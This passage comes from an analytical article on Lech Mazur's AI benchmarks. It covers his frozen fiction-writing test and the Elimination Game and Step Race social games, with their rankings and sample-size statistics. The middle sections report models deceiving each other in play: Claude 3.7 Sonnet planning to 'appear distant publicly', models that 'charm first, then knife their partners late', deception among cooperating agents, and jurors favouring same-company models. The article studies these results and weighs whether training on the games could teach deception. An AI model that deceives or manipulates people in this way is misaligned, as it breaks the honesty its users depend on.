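Models A, B and C each appear to have got worse, although they have written nothing new and the gaps between them are the same. In practice the gaps can also change, because new comparisons alter the estimates. Epoch AI therefore froze its data at the August 8, 2025 leaderboard, which covered 50 models. It applies the same rule to other benchmarks, and left out WebDev Arena, which also uses relative ratings.

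The freeze was reasonable, but the problem can be solved. Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Mazur could similarly keep a permanent set of reference stories and report how often each model beats them. That score would run from 0 to 1 and wouldn't change when another model was added, provided he also kept the same judges. It would eventually saturate, once models beat the reference stories nearly every time.

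Epoch AI describes the August 2025 leaderboard as the last with grades out of ten, but Mazur's archive includes a set of absolute ratings labelled version 4 and dated April 19, 2026. Changes to the rubric and the length of the stories would have made it hard to add later grades, so the move to pairwise comparison may not be the only reason the two sets of scores can't be combined.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists the test among the 59 behind the ECI, where it appears to be the only one about writing fiction. The frozen scores count toward the ECI of the models that have them, while newer models get their ECI from other tests. Inclusion suggests that Epoch AI found the results informative, though it doesn't mean Epoch AI has audited them. For benchmarks run by others, it relies on the creators to check the results and has less insight into how the creators produced them.

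Epoch AI's page for the test also carries the label "Flawed". Searches found no definition of the label or explanation for its use here. It probably doesn't just mean that a test is frozen, because it also appears on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about a coding test that Epoch AI was still updating in March 2026. The label may come from a "benchmark auditing initiative" that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that October. Epoch AI's stated reason for the freeze, that the new ratings don't fit its index, is not a criticism of the stories or the judges.

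## The Elimination Game and Step Race, and what a small number of games can show

In Mazur's multi-player games, a model's result depends partly on how the other models play. That makes memorised answers less useful than they are on fixed puzzles, but it also makes the rankings harder to interpret. Most published comment is about what the models wrote to each other rather than whether the rankings are right.

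### How the two games work

Each Elimination Game starts with eight models, labelled P1 to P8, according to Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*. In every round, each model makes a public statement of up to 80 words and ranks the others as partners for private talks. Pairs then exchange three sets of private messages, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words, and all the models vote secretly to remove one player. When two models remain, the six eliminated models act as a jury and vote out one of the finalists, so a model that betrayed its allies on the way to the final may need their support.

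In Step Race, three models race to a finish line 16 to 24 steps away. They talk in public, then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5 steps. A model moves only if no other model picked the same number.

Suppose the finish line is at 20. Model A proposes three different moves so that nobody collides, and the others agree. But B is lying when it agrees, because it can win the game by moving 5 steps to 20.

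| Model | Position | Agreed move | Secret pick | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 11 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

B and C collide, so neither moves, and A takes the lead by making the move it promised. If C had switched to 1, B would have won. A player that blocks the leader gives up its own move, so A and C would each rather have the other do it.

### What people made of the transcripts

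The blogger S. Anand compared the Elimination Game to the television show Survivor in *A Game of Bots* (April 2025). Anand described a way to draw 100 random messages from Mazur's logs and ask a model to pick the three scariest. In one message Anand quoted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans to keep an alliance strong in private but "appear distant publicly" while it wins over another player's vote. Anand had already found the AI 2027 scenario disturbing, and wrote that this analysis "adds to my worry". Anand also built *Elimination Game*, an interactive viewer that replays the games and gives examples of twelve kinds of "scary" behaviour.

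The messages are good evidence that models can plan a deception together when a game rewards it. They don't show how often this happens, because Anand was looking for the scariest ones. Some of the descriptions are also more alarming than the messages. *A Game of Bots* calls Mistral Small "quietly predatory" for suggesting that an ally help it vote out two strong players, which is ordinary play in a game where players must vote someone out every round.

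Still, deception evidently doesn't require a contest, so the games' rules probably don't explain all of it. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. They classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, and 21.65% when the agents were competing, though the exact figures depend on what counts as deception.

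A 2025 Hacker News discussion, "Benchmarking LLM social skills with an elimination game", was mostly friendly. Readers enjoyed the transcripts, especially a message in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusts its seat "with a confident yet approachable demeanor". One reader started building a similar game. Another wasn't sure what anyone should learn from the results, and a third thought the admirable choice for people in such a game would be to refuse to play.

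The most specific criticism came from a reader who said reasoning models have an advantage because they can plan privately before they speak. The reader also thought the rounds were too short for much coordination and wanted the code so that others could test different setups. Private planning wasn't decisive in the Elimination Game, since GPT-4.5 Preview, which doesn't reason before answering, came first in the version from about March 2025. It may matter more in Step Race, where the top five in about December 2025 were all reasoning models.

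A limited search found no papers that cite either game. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a contest between AI agents, compares that contest with nine other multi-agent tests, none of them Mazur's. SourcePulse's *elimination_game by lechmazur* recorded 297 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, for the Elimination Game's GitHub page.

### Who leads, and by how much

Mazur rates the models with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that works like chess's Elo ratings but allows more than two players. Each model has an estimated skill, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. Beating a highly rated opponent raises μ more than beating a weak one. The result depends on the order in which TrueSkill processes the games, so Mazur repeats the calculation with the games shuffled, 500 times for Step Race. This removes the effect of game order but adds no evidence about the models.

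| Game | Rank | Player | μ | σ | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination Game, about March 2025 | 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.68 | 0.28 | 306 |
| | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 6.66 | 0.30 | 273 |
| | 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.32 | 0.23 | 458 |
| | 24 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.22 | 0.23 | 459 |
| Step Race, about December 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 | 5.49 | 0.72 | 386 |
| | 2 | o3 | 5.32 | 0.72 | 376 |
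| | 3 | GPT-5.1 | 5.29 | 0.72 | 356 |
| | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5.03 | 0.71 | 459 |
| | 26 | Silent Greedy | 2.96 | 0.69 | 725 |

The Elimination Game's top two were effectively tied. The gap between first and last was nearly ten times its combined uncertainty, so the ranking certainly separated strong players from weak ones. These leaders are probably out of date, since Mazur was still updating the project in January 2026, but searches found no later table.

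The top four in Step Race are also too close to separate, with less than one σ between first and fourth. In *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, Mazur gives a total of 5,185 matches, although the models' appearances in the table add up to nearly 8,400 three-player games. The lower figure may be out of date.

A simple script called Silent Greedy is a more serious problem for reading Step Race as a test of social reasoning. It never speaks and always picks 5, yet it finished above 43 of the 68 models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Mazur deserves credit for including such scripts, because without them the middle of the ranking would look much more meaningful. The leading models clearly play better. GPT-5 won 64% of its games, counting shared wins as fractions, while Silent Greedy won 42%.

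Some models also rank differently in the two games. GPT-4.5 Preview, first in the Elimination Game, came 66th of 75 in Step Race, about level with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Managing alliances and guessing an opponent's next move are evidently different skills, and neither ranking is a safe measure of "social reasoning" in general.

### How many games are enough

An average player in an eight-player game should win one time in eight. Over 100 games, the 95% margin of error on that win rate is

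1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

The model's true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, a range that includes both poor and good players. Mazur had more data. His 24 models played about 1,224 Elimination Games, an average of 408 appearances each. This reduces the margin of error to about 3.2 percentage points, which is still wide for comparing two models that differ by only a point or two.

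How large a sample needs to be depends on how much the models differ. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a game very similar to the Elimination Game, but doesn't cite Mazur. Seven models talk privately, make public pitches and vote each other out until two remain, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models, so the average model appeared about 143 times (999 × 7 / 49), although one appeared only once and another 289 times.

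Murphy gives each model a skill, λ, and assumes that its chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

P(model i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇).

GPT-5.5 ranked first with an estimated skill of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while an average player would win 14%. The margin of error on that win rate, about 8 points either way, hardly matters with so large a lead. The order of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-codex is much less certain, since Murphy's estimates imply only about a 66% chance that GPT-5.2 is the better player. A few hundred appearances can be enough to identify a model that is far ahead, but may not be enough to rank the models behind it.

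Mazur gets more information from each game because he uses the full finishing order, while Murphy counts only who won. Suppose one model has a skill of 1.5 and its seven opponents each have a skill of 1. Under Murphy's formula, it wins 17.6% of eight-player games (1.5/8.5), compared with 12.5% for an average player. It also finishes above any given opponent 60% of the time (1.5/2.5), compared with 50% for an average player.

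Mazur appears to award 1 point for first place, 0 for last and equal steps in between. On that scale, the stronger model would average 0.60 points, compared with 0.50 for an average player. This gain is about twice the gain in its win rate, while luck affects a single game about equally on both measures. Mazur would therefore need only about a quarter as many games to detect the model's advantage as he would by counting wins. Murphy acknowledges that estimating skill takes longer when only winners are counted.

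This is a good reply to the complaint that there are too few games, as long as finishing sixth rather than seventh reflects skill.

Running more games also can't make up for testing only a few models. Fu ran 90,720 games for *Who's the Impostor?*, using a simpler game in which players describe a word and vote for the player they think has a different one. Models that were better at spotting the impostor tended to do better overall, but with only nine models, this pattern could easily have been chance.

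### How much depends on the other players

A model can last a long time in the Elimination Game because the other players see little reason to vote it out. A Hacker News commenter described something similar in videos of models playing Mafia, where GPT-4o often survived because the others seemed to treat it as gullible, while stronger models were eliminated early. This is only an anecdote, but it would be sensible for players to remove stronger opponents first.

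Mazur's chart of how often each finalist wins can help show whether a model survives by being harmless, since such a model should struggle to persuade a jury. One reader of the 2025 discussion noticed that o3-mini won 63% of its finals, while o1 won only slightly more than half. The reader also noticed that o3-mini and DeepSeek had the most first places without leading the ranking, and guessed that they played riskier strategies. They may also have had more first places because they had played more games. Mazur's chart of first places doesn't divide wins by games, and by about March 2025 both models had played more than GPT-4.5 Preview.

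Weak opponents can also distort a ranking. In *MINDGAMES*, a few agents made so many errors in the game Secret Mafia that the ranking could reflect how well other agents survived those errors as much as how well they played. Mazur has said that some weaker models in the Elimination Game lose track of who is still playing. He could check whether this affects the top models' ratings by recalculating them from games without the models that do this most often.

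Murphy also found that models on the jury were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than models from other companies were. The estimate was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 for Anthropic's, though Anthropic's result could be chance. Players had anonymous names, so jurors may have been responding to a familiar style. Murphy accepts that this calls the rating formula into question, because the formula assumes that a model is equally skilled against every opponent. Mazur's logs should allow the same check on his juries.

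Results in these games are relative to the pool, as are the ratings in his writing test, but in the games a change of opponents can also change how well a strategy works. Silent Greedy does well only because other players sometimes pick numbers other than 5. Three copies of it would all pick 5 every turn and never leave the start.

Seating and prompts are smaller worries. When a reader asked whether P1 won more often than P8, Mazur replied that he at first had too few games to see an effect, but that P1 now seemed to do better. If he assigns seats at random, any such advantage should mostly even out over hundreds of games. Changing the prompt, for instance to give every model a private place to plan, could matter more, but searches found nobody who had tried this with Mazur's game.

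Games can still be a useful way to test models. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* found that interactive games separated models better than standard benchmarks did. Murphy also points out that there is no maximum score, because a new model can always beat the current leader. The ranking could still stop being informative if the best models beat each other about equally often. A company could prepare for the games by practising against its rivals' models, but it couldn't memorise a winning answer.

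### Whether models should get better at these games

Mazur's worry that training models to do well at Step Race would teach them to deceive is plausible, but the results don't show that deception is the only way to improve. Silent Greedy beat most of the models without lying. In the Elimination Game, a Hacker News reader noticed that GPT-4.5 Preview came first while betraying its partners less than almost any other model. But Mazur describes large models in Step Race that "charm first, then knife their partners late", and training a model only to win would give it no reason to prefer honest strategies.

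A Hacker News commenter raised the same concern when Google added Werewolf, another game of hidden roles and lies, to the tests in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, asking whether anyone really wanted models to climb that leaderboard. But measuring how well models deceive is useful for safety, and the harm would come mainly from training them to score higher.

Mazur suggested designing tests for AIs that defend people against other AIs, and thought it might be better to keep the tests private. That would make them harder to train on, but outsiders couldn't read the transcripts, which have attracted more interest than the rankings.
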